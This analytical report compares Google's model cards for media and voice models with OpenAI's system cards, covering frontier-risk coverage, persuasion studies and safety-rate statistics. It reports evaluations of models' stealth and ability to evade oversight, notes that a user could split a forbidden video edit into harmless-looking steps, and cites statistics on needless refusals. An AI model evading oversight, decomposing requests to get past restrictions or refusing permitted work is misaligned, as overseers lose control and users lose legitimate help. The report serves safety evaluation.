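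The current status of the restriction matters more with Omni 1.2 Flash. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that the model is supposed to produce more natural speech and lets users edit a video over several turns of conversation. Nangia also announced editing of clips up to 15 seconds long, long enough for a person to say several sentences. These features don't show that Google has lifted the restriction, since the speech could belong to invented characters. But editing over several turns could make a restriction harder to enforce, because a user can split a forbidden change into small steps that each look harmless. A safety test of Omni 1.2 Flash should therefore cover the finished video as well as each request.

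## Checking whether a card applies the Frontier Safety Framework

The tests covered so far concern everyday misuse, such as hateful pictures and fake videos. The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is for rarer and much larger harms, and a card can cover one kind of harm well and leave out the other. To find out whether Google applied the framework to a media or audio model, readers can first check whether the card mentions the framework. They can then check which model Google tested, because it is often not the one the card describes.

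### Sorting the cards

The table groups the cards by what Google reports in them about severe risk. A reference model is a tested model whose frontier-safety results another model's card relies on. "Unconfirmed" means the wording on severe risk still needs checking.

| Approach to severe risk | Cards | Google's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Findings without the framework's name | Veo 2 (April 2025), Veo 3 (May 2025) | Low risk or limited capability for weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and tool use |
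| No statement | Imagen 4, Lyria 3, Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) | None |
| No statement, but a reference to another card | Veo 3.1 Lite | Refers to the Veo 3 card for the evaluation approach |
| Framework named, with results from a reference model | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Gemini 3.5 Audio | Unlikely to reach any Critical Capability Level (CCL) |
| Unconfirmed | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Gemini 3 Pro Image, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image, Gemini 3.1 Flash Audio, Lyria 3.5, Gemini 3.8 Audio, Nano Banana 2.1, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, and the revised Veo 3 and Omni Flash cards | Unconfirmed |

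The Veo 2 card describes the risks as low for self-replication, tool use, cybersecurity and CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). The Veo 3 card, published six weeks later, reports "little evidence" of the first three risks and "limited domain specific capability" for CBRNE. It doesn't define "limited" or give a level that would have stopped the launch.

The findings are believable, since a video generator can't write and run code. They show that Google considered severe risks, but not that it applied the framework. The categories also differ from those in the current framework, which doesn't list explosives and has no separate levels for tool use or self-replication. The framework does have a level for harmful manipulation, which is probably the most relevant severe risk for a video model, but the Veo cards cover it only in their remarks on deepfakes.

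The Omni Flash card is the most confusing of the cards with no statement about the framework. Neither the Google DeepMind web page nor the PDF has one, but the PDF links to the frontier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind probably attached the link to a phrase about its safety approach to "our other Gemini models". The report came out six months before Omni Flash and has no results for it, so it isn't a frontier assessment of the video model.

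Six of the unconfirmed cards are newer than the latest version of the framework, from 17 April 2026. If Google applied that version, these cards should mention the framework's newer Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) as well as CCLs. The reference model also matters, because Google has usually relied on its most generally capable model at the time. The Google DeepMind index dates the Gemini 4 Argon card to 13 October 2026. The Omni 1.2 Flash card came out three weeks later, so an assessment based only on Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably have been out of date.

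### What the framework requires

The framework has changed three times since Google introduced it in May 2024. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute measures training computation plus gains from better algorithms. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presented stronger security protocols as the main feature of version 2.0, which followed on 4 February 2025.

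Google released Veo 2 while version 1.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework was in force, but published the model's card when version 2.0 was in force. The first Veo 3 card and the Imagen 4 card also date from that later period.

The table compares the next two versions, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which are the ones relevant to the Gemini cards.

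| Question | Version 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Version 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does Google test? | New frontier models, for their first external release | New frontier models, before their first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as small trials |
| When does it test a later version? | When the version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | When that is true and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk |
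| Does a new modality matter? | Not among the examples of what Google checks | Listed among the characteristics Google considers |
| Which levels apply? | CCLs | CCLs and TCLs |
| Must Google publish the results? | No | No |

Version 3.1 of the framework, the first with a glossary, defines frontier models as highly general models whose reasoning and agentic abilities (carrying out tasks over many steps) are close to those of Google's other models, or better. Imagen and Veo almost certainly don't fit that definition, and Omni Flash probably doesn't either. The lack of a frontier statement in their cards is therefore compatible with the framework. Google DeepMind may check non-frontier models for capability changes, but doesn't promise to.

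Under the glossary, two versions are the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Flash Live derives from Gemini 3 Pro, so Google can reasonably regard it as a later version that doesn't automatically need a full set of tests. Whether it needs them depends on whether speech counts as a meaningful new capability. Version 3.1 lists modality as something to consider but leaves the judgement to Google.

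Both versions are stricter about what Google does when a model reaches a dangerous level than about what it tells the public. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google aims to inform the appropriate government authorities and may also inform other organisations. Neither version promises a public report for each model, so the frontier paragraphs in the cards go further than the framework requires. On its page about the framework, Google DeepMind directs readers to safety reports for full results and to model cards for summaries. A copy of the page from July 2026 listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report.

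The two TCLs cover harms that are significant but not severe. A model reaches the first if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of a CBRN (CBRNE without explosives) attack with significant harm. The second concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to understand and use the details of its own situation. Its definition is almost identical to an exploratory CCL's in version 3.0, so Google partly renamed an existing level. No TCL covers cyberattacks or manipulation.

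A card may link to a version of the framework that was already out of date when the card was published. The June 2026 PDF for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate links to version 3.0, although version 3.1 had been out for at least six weeks. The February 2026 PDFs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image also link to version 3.0, but it was current then. The cards for Flash Live and Gemini 3.5 Audio don't specify a version. Version 3.0 was current when the Flash Live card was published, while the August card for Gemini 3.5 Audio uses TCLs, which points to version 3.1. The cards for the text models Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash cite the April 2026 framework.

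### Tracing the claim about Flash Live

The claim that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is unlikely to reach any Critical Capability Level (CCL) is based on tests of other models. Tracing the claim back to those tests requires reading three documents.

The first is the Flash Live card of 26 March 2026. The model accepts audio, images, video and text, and responds in speech or text. Google DeepMind reports no frontier-safety test of Flash Live itself. It relies instead on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, a mode that gives the model more time to reason, and describes Flash Live as "less capable". The card attributes this comparison to Google's assessments but gives no scores. Its three published benchmarks cover only voice models, not 3.1 Pro, so they can't confirm this. The claim is still plausible, since Google designed Flash Live for quick conversation and 3.1 Pro for its most complex tasks.

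The second document is the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accepts the same four kinds of input but produces only text. Google DeepMind ran a full evaluation, mostly in Deep Think mode, and concluded that the model had not reached any CCL. The model also stayed below the alert thresholds in every area except cyberattacks. An alert threshold is a warning level set somewhat below a CCL to give Google time to respond before a later model reaches the CCL.

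Google refers readers to the third document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for details of the tests. The report covers Gemini 3 Pro, on which Google based both Flash Live and 3.1 Pro. The table combines the report's methods and results with the later results for 3.1 Pro.

| Area | Main tests of Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
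|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Multiple-choice and open-ended questions, expert red teaming, outside testing | Accurate, but generally too little detail or novelty to help much | Highly accurate and actionable, but still incomplete at critical stages |
| Cyberattacks | 12 hard tasks and 13 simulated attacks from start to finish | Solved 11 of the 12 tasks and none of the 13 attacks | Better than Gemini 3 Pro, but no scores given |
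| Harmful manipulation | Study of 610 people | More persuasive than flashcards, with no significant change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Highest odds ratio 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro |
| Automated AI research | Five research tasks from the benchmark RE-Bench | Average score 1.04, relative to a human solution | Average score 1.27 |
| Misalignment | 11 situational-awareness tasks and 4 stealth tasks | Solved 3 of 11 and 1 of 4 | Almost 100% success on three difficult awareness tasks, but inconsistent on others |

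Some of the tests were demanding. For the cyber tasks, Google let the model run commands and search the web, and gave it between 10 and 200 attempts at each task, counting a single success as a solution. In one AI research task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. These results are good evidence of how a text model works with software, but the Gemini 3 Pro report describes no test in which a model answered in speech or video.

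Google ran its full set of CBRN tests and its misalignment tests for Gemini 3 Pro on a similar, earlier version of the model. The outside testers also used an earlier version. Google judged that the final version had no material change in capability, and ran limited additional CBRN tests on it as a precaution.

For evidence from real laboratory work, Google considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The trial measured whether language models helped novices with physical tasks relevant to a biological threat, compared with having only the internet. It included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, so a reader who traces this evidence back from a speech model from March 2026 reaches a text model from the previous generation.

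Each step therefore adds an assumption. The reader has to assume that the earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro behaved like the final one, that Google tested 3.1 Pro in much the same way, and that Flash Live is weaker in the areas that matter. The first two assumptions seem fairly safe, because the versions were similar and Google reports new results for 3.1 Pro in every area. The third is harder to judge because Flash Live has speech, which 3.1 Pro lacks.

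### Less capable, similar or nothing new

Google's argument varies by card. It describes Flash Live as "less capable" than 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image as "likely to perform similarly" to 3.1 Pro. In the August 2026 card for Gemini 3.5 Audio, Google claims that the models have no "meaningful new" relevant capabilities and no material increases in performance.

The differences matter if the reference model is close to a dangerous level. Suppose a single score could measure a dangerous skill, with the reference model at *r* and the CCL at a higher score, *T*. A variant that scores no higher than *r* must be below *T*, however close *r* is to *T*. But if the variant is only similar to the reference model, it could score higher by some amount *e*, and it is below *T* only if *e* is smaller than *T* − *r*. Google doesn't publish *e* or *T* − *r*.

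For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, the gap is probably smallest in cybersecurity, where 3.1 Pro had already passed the alert threshold. I doubt this wording hides a real danger, because an image generator is a poor tool for hacking. But the comparison with 3.1 Pro is strange, because Google DeepMind based the image model on Gemini 3 Flash and doesn't specify the tests on which an image generator and a text model would perform similarly.

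The wording in the Gemini 3.5 Audio card changed within about three months:

| | June 2026 card | August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Live Translate | Live Translate, Transcribe and Transcribe Live |
| Reference models | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Comparison | Less capable | No meaningful new relevant capabilities or material increases in performance |
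| Levels that the reference models did not reach | CCLs | TCLs and CCLs |
| Conclusion about the audio models | Unlikely to reach any CCL | Unlikely to reach any CCL |

Google DeepMind's August wording suits a voice model better than its June wording. A model can be less capable overall and still have one new ability that matters, and the August wording at least addresses that possibility. It also resembles the framework's rule for deciding when to repeat tests. But the card gives no evidence for the new comparison, so readers can't tell whether Google tested the effect of speech or judged it unimportant without testing.

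The conclusion is also narrower than the claim about the reference models. Google reports that those models reached neither kind of level, but then rules out only CCLs for the audio models. This may be a drafting mistake. A week later, Google used almost the same argument in the Gemini 3.8 Flash card and ruled out both kinds of level.

The published evidence on TCLs also has a gap. The index dates the Gemini 3.1 Pro card to 19 February 2026, two months before Google introduced TCLs. The card's misalignment result can largely serve as a result for the stealth and situational-awareness TCL because the definitions are so similar. The card has no equivalent result for the CBRN TCL, which concerns less severe attacks than the old CCL. Google may have tested 3.1 Pro again or reinterpreted the earlier results, but the August audio card doesn't state which.

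Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) does report results for both TCLs, which show why readers should open the reference model's card. The model reached no TCL or CCL, but it crossed the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Some experts obtained accurate, actionable information covering every stage of both weapons scenarios they tested. Google still placed the model below the CCL because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it towards some of the details.

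The CBRN result is hard to reconcile with the order of the levels. A TCL is supposed to capture lesser harms at a lower level of capability than a CCL, so one might expect a model close to the CCL to have passed the TCL already. Google says Gemini 3.7 Flash lacks the expert knowledge and practical depth to complete its "priority harm journeys". Perhaps the scenarios differed, or people without expert training couldn't have obtained the same information. The separate frontier safety report on Gemini 3.7, which Google links from the card, may explain the result.

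"Did not reach any level" can describe a model well below every level or one that has already set off two warnings. None of this makes a transcription model a likely source of weapons advice.

### Where the inference is strong

Google has a good case for using reference models, because full testing is expensive and it makes sense to spend most of the effort on the most capable model. If that model can't complete a sophisticated cyberattack, a weaker related model that generates images almost certainly can't. Google also uses reference models for text models, as the Gemini 3.8 Flash card shows, so the method isn't a shortcut reserved for media models.

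The inference is strongest for automated AI research and for most of cybersecurity. These harms depend on planning, writing code and using software over many steps. Speech adds little to these skills, and 3.1 Pro should be better at all of them than Flash Live. The same is true of misalignment, where the tests measure whether a model can reason about its situation and evade oversight.

Google DeepMind built its main cyber benchmark around four skills: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and staying hidden. But attackers often get into a system by deceiving a person, for example by phoning an employee and asking for a password. A model that generates a convincing voice could help with such a call without improving any of the four skills. The benchmark could therefore miss this help, which would matter most for attacks in which the call is the hardest step.

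For CBRN weapons, the inference is strong for knowledge, because if 3.1 Pro leaves out critical details, a less capable model is unlikely to supply them in text or speech. The inference is less certain for practical help. Google acknowledges that its tests are uncertain proxies for physical work, which can depend on skills that are hard to put into words. Flash Live can watch live video and talk at the same time, so in principle it could correct someone's technique as they worked. That could make the same knowledge more useful than a page of text, although the model would still need to have it. A laboratory trial that included a live voice assistant would help to settle the question.

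### Persuasion by voice and video

The inference is weakest for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this CCL if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google calls the level exploratory and expects it to change as research develops.

The study behind the Gemini 3 Pro result recruited people in the UK through Prolific, an online research platform. Of the 610 participants, 421 talked with an AI chatbot. Google had instructed the chatbot to persuade them of a particular position and told it about manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Google measured participants' opinions before and after, and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

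Google reported the difference as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a change in the two groups. Suppose 20% of the people who read the flashcards changed their minds, which is odds of 1 to 4. An odds ratio of 3.6, the highest in Google's results, would raise the odds to 0.9 to 1, meaning about 47% of the people who talked with the chatbot changed their minds. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 2.4 to 5.4. The 20% is hypothetical, but the example shows how large an effect can be without reaching Google's alert threshold. Google doesn't give the threshold's value in its summary of the results for either model.

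The report doesn't describe a version of the study with a spoken or video chatbot. The newer results don't cover one either. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind measured manipulation in "one-on-one direct conversations", but the model produces only text. Google also concedes that its testing conditions may not bring out a model's full abilities and that attackers could operate at a larger scale.

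Google could argue that persuasion depends mainly on finding the right argument and adapting it to the listener, and that a less capable model should be worse at both, whatever voice it uses. Google could also argue that Gemini 3 Pro's results were not close to the alert threshold, so speech would need to have a large effect to bring a model to that threshold.

But Google's own results weaken the first part of that argument. Gemini 3 Pro was more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro on many tests, and it used manipulative cues more often. Even so, the study found no statistically significant difference in how well the two models persuaded people. So even if Flash Live is "less capable", that is weak evidence that it poses less of this risk.

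Speech might help because a voice can convey warmth, urgency or authority, and people may find it harder to interrupt a speaker than to stop reading. But text lets people read a complicated argument at their own pace, and an artificial voice might make them more suspicious. The Google studies can't show whether speech helps overall because none of them compares it with text.

The answer also depends on what the voice model does. A transcription model writes down other people's words, and Live Translate repeats them in another language, so neither has much opportunity to choose an argument. Google's claim that these models add nothing new is easiest to accept for transcription. Flash Live is more important to test because it chooses its own words and keeps up a conversation. Its March card is also the one with the older wording, and even the joint Flash Audio card is two days older than version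 3.1 of the framework.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Google could give the same model the same instructions, have one group of participants read its answers and another hear them, and compare changes in belief and behaviour. If 47% of the readers changed their minds, the study would need about 600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 55% among the listeners, at the usual 5% significance level. Each group would be about as large as the whole Gemini 3 Pro study. A smaller study could still find or rule out an effect large enough to bring a model close to the threshold.

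The manipulation CCL also fits video generators poorly, because it refers to changes "over the course of interactions with the model". Google's study followed that definition by having people talk with a chatbot. Someone who sees a fake video on social media hasn't interacted with Veo or Omni Flash, and the person who made the video isn't the one being persuaded. A false clip of a politician could therefore mislead a large audience without affecting the test's result.

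To measure that risk, Google would need to show people generated videos and compare their reactions with those of people who read the same claims as text. The test should measure whether viewers believe the event happened separately from whether their political opinions or behaviour change, because a viewer can believe a video is real without changing their vote. It should also include clips made by editing a real person's speech. Google restricted this kind of editing in Omni Flash in May 2026.

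## Comparing the cards with OpenAI's documents for new modalities

OpenAI has also released image, video and voice generators, so its documents show how much a developer can publish about the same risks. For images and voice, OpenAI reports far more safety figures than Google does. Google reports more about quality and known weaknesses, and it documents its tests for severe risks better, although it ran those tests on text models. OpenAI's September 2026 image card leaves out several kinds of results that the company published in 2025.

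### Choosing documents to compare

Developers' testing habits change quickly, so a fair comparison needs documents on the same modality from about the same time. The table shows the closest useful matches.

| Modality | Google's card | OpenAI's document | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 2025 | Imagen 4, 20 May 2025 | GPT-4o image addendum, 25 March 2025 | 56 days |
| Images, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2), 26 February 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.5, 8 September 2026 | 194 days |
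| Video | Veo 3, 23 May 2025 | Sora 2, September 2025 | About 4 months |
| Voice, historical | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 26 March 2026 | GPT-4o, 8 August 2024 | About 19 months |
| Voice, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 26 March 2026 | GPT-Live, 8 July 2026 | 104 days |

The card for Nano Banana 2 Lite is closer in date to Images 2.5, but its safety text is much the same as the Nano Banana 2 card's, and it also has no safety figures.

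A Google card describes a model, while an OpenAI system card usually describes a model inside a product, together with its filters and monitoring. This partly explains why OpenAI writes more about safeguards, but not why Google leaves out violation rates, since Google ran its content tests for Veo with filters on and so has results for the whole system.

Each company writes and scores its own tests, so the documents are better for comparing what the companies disclose than how safe their models are. Readers can compare which risks each company names, how it tests for them, what rates it publishes, who did the testing, what it reports about how well its safeguards work, whether it assessed severe risks, and when it published.

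### Images in 2025

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers image generation in its GPT-4o chat model. Imagen 4 makes pictures by removing noise, but GPT-4o is autoregressive, meaning it produces each piece of an image based on the earlier ones. It can also put legible text in pictures and rework photographs that users upload. OpenAI warned that, without safeguards, people could use it to alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them, or to produce diagrams for making weapons.

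A request has to pass three checks before the user sees an image:

1. The chat model decides whether to refuse or to call the image tool.
2. Classifiers examine the text and any uploaded images, and can stop the tool from generating anything.
3. After generation, more classifiers and a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies examine the picture, and can block it.

OpenAI applies stricter versions of these checks to users it believes are under 18.

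OpenAI hired outside red teamers through its own network and Scale AI, then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. It also generated thousands of synthetic conversations and ran a set of text prompts based on real-world scenarios. For each set, it measured how often the system avoided producing unsafe output and refusing permitted requests, as two separate scores. The table shows those scores as failure rates.

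| Test prompts | Unsafe output, checks 2 and 3 only | Unsafe output, all checks | Needless refusals, checks 2 and 3 only | Needless refusals, all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red teamers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse requests cut unsafe output by about a third but more than doubled needless refusals. Both effects were larger for violent, abusive and hateful images. On 1,266 prompts from people, unsafe output fell from 8.6% to 4.8%, while needless refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. The safety score alone does not show the rise in needless refusals.

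The last row of the table is puzzling because one would expect real-world requests to cause fewer violations than attacks. OpenAI drew the real-world prompts from across its safety categories, so they probably represent sensitive requests rather than everything people ask for. The harmless ones also seem to have been easy to recognize as harmless, since the system needlessly refused so few.

For instructions on illicit activities, OpenAI reports a safety score of 0.999 on 25 prompts from people, but doesn't explain how it calculated the score. It can't be the simple share of prompts that passed, since a single failure would lower that to 0.96. OpenAI may have averaged repeated tries or adjusted the score. The score of 0.977 on 309 synthetic prompts on the same subject is better evidence.

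OpenAI also measured how well a safeguard for children works. At launch, OpenAI didn't allow users to edit photorealistic pictures of children, so it needed a classifier to recognise them. In a test with 1,113 such pictures, the classifier found 97%. Its precision was 80%, meaning that about one in five of the pictures it flagged didn't show a photorealistic child. OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children. Google lists safeguards in the Imagen 4 card but gives no comparable figures.

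The bias results are the most detailed of any document compared here. OpenAI asked for pictures of people without specifying their gender, race or skin tone, and repeated each prompt 20 times. The table shows the results for prompts that asked for one person.

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| People classified as white | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |
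| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% |

The overall shares understate the stereotyping. If GPT-4o had a 21% chance of drawing a woman for every prompt, all 20 pictures for a prompt would show the same gender less than 1% of the time. That happened for 54% of the prompts, so the model must have associated many descriptions strongly with men or with women. OpenAI's entropy score supports this. It runs from 0, when every picture falls into one group, to 1, when the groups are equally common. A uniform 79–21 split would score about 0.74, but GPT-4o scored only 0.27, presumably because OpenAI calculated the score for each prompt and then averaged.

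OpenAI also checked for the opposite error, in which a model adds diversity that contradicts the request, for example in a picture of the American founding fathers. GPT-4o matched the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3.

The Imagen 4 card, published eight weeks later, has no equivalent of these tables, and Google used only internal red teamers. The card does describe Imagen's architecture, the filtering of its training data and its limitations. OpenAI's addendum has almost nothing on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o to make images and no general list of the model's weaknesses.

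The addendum also covers artists' styles and public figures, which Google's card doesn't treat as separate risks. OpenAI made the model refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. OpenAI allowed pictures of adult public figures, with limits on uses such as erotic and hateful imagery, and let those people opt out.

### Images in 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. OpenAI published the card in September, on the day it began rolling them out. It has since launched a faster successor, described in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Images 2.6 has its own system card, which is the better starting point for assessing it, because the figures below are for the September models.

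The safeguards are similar to those of 2025, with one useful addition. OpenAI's April card for Images 2.0 listed separate classifiers for prompts and uploaded images, and a check of the finished picture. The September card adds analysis of the uploaded image and the prompt together, to catch harmful edits that can't be detected from either one alone.

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images and sorted the results into three groups.

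| Outcome | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 77.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
| Blocked | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| Unsafe image shown | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

The new models look safer than Images 2.0, but none of the differences in the last row was statistically significant. The test shows at most that OpenAI found no clear decline in safety.

Separating blocked images from safe ones shows how much the system depends on its filters. For sexual content, Sunburst produced a safe image for only 10.4% of the prompts, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and users would have seen an unsafe image for 0.52%. If someone bypassed the safeguards, the share of unsafe images could in theory approach 90%, although some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless ones. Google doesn't publish this breakdown for Nano Banana 2.

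Unlike the 2025 addendum, the September card doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but some of the numbers can be inferred from the percentages. For sexual content, the three models' rates of unsafe images were 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07%. The smallest test that fits these rates has 193 prompts, with one, two and four failures. The smallest that fits the extremism results has 39. Both new models had no failures on extremism, but if the test had only 39 independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate would be 7.4%. By the same method, Sunburst's apparent increase in unsafe images on requests about wrongdoing, from 2.45% to 2.86%, could be a difference of one image in 245.

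The September card also leaves out the rate of needless refusals, bias results and outside red teaming, all of which OpenAI had reported in 2025. The share of safe images doesn't show how often the model refuses harmless requests, because every prompt in that test was meant to cause a violation. Without bias results, readers can't tell from the card whether Images 2.5 still draws mostly men. OpenAI may have run all three kinds of test again without reporting them.

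Google's Nano Banana 2 card has 62 Elo scores for quality and no safety rates, while OpenAI's Images 2.5 card has 90 safety percentages and no quality scores. Google also lists specific weaknesses, whereas OpenAI mainly describes what has improved.

### What a rate of 1.09% means

A rate of 1.09% means users would see about 11 unsafe images for every 1,000 test prompts. OpenAI warns that the rate doesn't represent ordinary use, because it wrote the prompts to be difficult.

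To estimate the ordinary rate, one would need to know what share of real requests, *s*, is as difficult as the test prompts, and how often the remaining requests fail, *b*. The overall rate would then be

*s* × 1.09% + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

The card gives neither *s* nor *b*. If one request in 1,000 were as difficult as the test prompts and the others never failed, the overall rate would be about 11 unsafe images per million requests. In November, OpenAI said people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. At that volume, there would be about 44,000 unsafe images a week, or about 440,000 if one request in 100 were difficult. The true figure could be outside this range, since both shares are invented and *b* is unlikely to be exactly zero.

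The rate per prompt also understates how likely a persistent user is to succeed. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 prompts of this difficulty would have a 42% chance of getting at least one unsafe image. People who learn from each refusal might do better, though OpenAI could suspend their accounts first.

### Video and the use of people's likenesses

The closest OpenAI counterpart to the Veo 3 card is the Sora 2 system card of September 2025. Google released Veo 3.1 the following month, so the January 2026 revision of the Veo 3 card may be a better match than the May 2025 original, if it covers the newer model. The most useful things to compare are rates for sexual videos of real people and whether each system checks that a person has agreed to appear.

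The companies' rules for other products show why the second point matters. For GPT-4o's images, OpenAI allowed adult public figures by default and expected those who objected to opt out. Google Cloud's filters for Veo reject photorealistic videos of prominent people. Google's approach protects people who don't know they need to object, but it also blocks some satire and educational material, which OpenAI cited to justify its more permissive rule. Neither rule does much to protect private people, who depend on the filters for sexual and abusive content or on a consent requirement.

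OpenAI's rules on generating images of children were also looser. OpenAI allowed GPT-4o to make photorealistic pictures of children, but not to edit photographs of them. For Veo, Google Cloud rejects requests to show children unless the developer has special permission. OpenAI based its classifier for detecting children on one it had already used for Sora.

The system card for Images 2.6 is the newest OpenAI document to check for moving images, because the model can turn pictures into animated GIFs, and a GIF of a real person carries some of the risks of a short, silent video. Sora isn't among the models in the eight latest updates on *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of safety documents.

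### Voice: GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is too old to compare fairly with Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, but it shows that the risks of voice models were well known long before Google published that card. OpenAI also prepared a separate version, *Model Card for GPT-4o*, for a US government programme that approves cloud services. That version describes the system card as focusing on speech-to-speech use.

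OpenAI put five audio risks at the top of the card:

- unauthorised voice generation, such as speech in a real person's voice without permission
- speaker identification, or recognising someone from their voice
- ungrounded inferences about a speaker and guesses at sensitive traits
- forbidden content in spoken form
- erotic and violent speech

The Flash Live card reports no safety test for any of the first three. The last two are closer to Google's six policy categories, which also apply to text.

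OpenAI rated persuasion separately, as one of the severe risks covered by its Preparedness Framework. In 2024, it gave GPT-4o a "medium" rating for persuasion, the model's highest in any category, and "low" ratings for cybersecurity and biological threats.

### Voice: GPT-Live in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) is a much better match. GPT-Live-1 and its smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, can listen and speak at the same time. They can also delegate, passing a difficult request to a more capable OpenAI model and speaking its answer. OpenAI tested them with delegation on, as it is in ChatGPT.

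OpenAI built two new sets of safety tests. One uses recordings of conversations with Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's earlier voice feature, from people who had agreed to share them. For the other, OpenAI wrote difficult prompts based on its policies and converted them to speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the older model. Higher scores are safer, and 1 is the maximum.

| Category | Real recordings, older model | Real recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech, older model | Synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 |
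|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | Not reported | Not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | Not reported | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

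The comparison favours GPT-Live-1. OpenAI built the tests around cases that the older models had handled badly, so a new model that was no better overall but failed on different prompts would still appear better. The scores are more useful for showing where GPT-Live-1 remains weak.

Emotional reliance is the clearest example. GPT-Live-1 improved on synthetic prompts but got its lowest score, 0.82, on real recordings. This was slightly below the older model's score, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that users may keep trying to steer the model. The recordings are therefore the more relevant test for this risk, but a test of individual responses can't measure reliance that builds over time.

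The tables also measure what the model says more than how it sounds. For the real recordings, OpenAI transcribed the audio before generating and grading the model's response. If the model worked from the transcript, the test couldn't show whether it notices distress in someone's voice.

OpenAI dealt with most voice-specific risks through red teaming. Internal and external testers worked in several languages and tried the models without the surrounding safeguards. Their subjects included impersonation, speaker identification, inference of sensitive traits, childlike voices, scams and manipulation, and distorted audio. OpenAI reports that the models complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default, so it concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It describes the resulting fixes as robust. OpenAI gives no rates or tester numbers to support either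 finding, and the score of 0.82 suggests that some of the emotional reliance problem remained.

The GPT-Live card describes safeguards as a caller would experience them. The system checks both sides of the conversation as it happens and can redirect or interrupt a response, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or end the call. OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to GPT-Live's audio on 31 July, about three weeks after publishing the card. For Flash Live, Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, which describes a text model's safeguards.

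Google's card is better on capability, with results from three benchmarks. The GPT-Live card has no capability scores.

### Voice releases outside ChatGPT

The July card covers GPT-Live in ChatGPT. On 10 September, OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers and let them connect it to other companies' models as well as its own. OpenAI had argued in July that delegated work would have the safeguards of the OpenAI model doing it, but that doesn't apply if a developer chooses another company's model. The safety scores may not apply either, since OpenAI measured them with delegation to its own models. OpenAI had also promised to reassess cybersecurity before giving the voice models more tools. Developers need to know whether it did so before the September release, and what it concluded.

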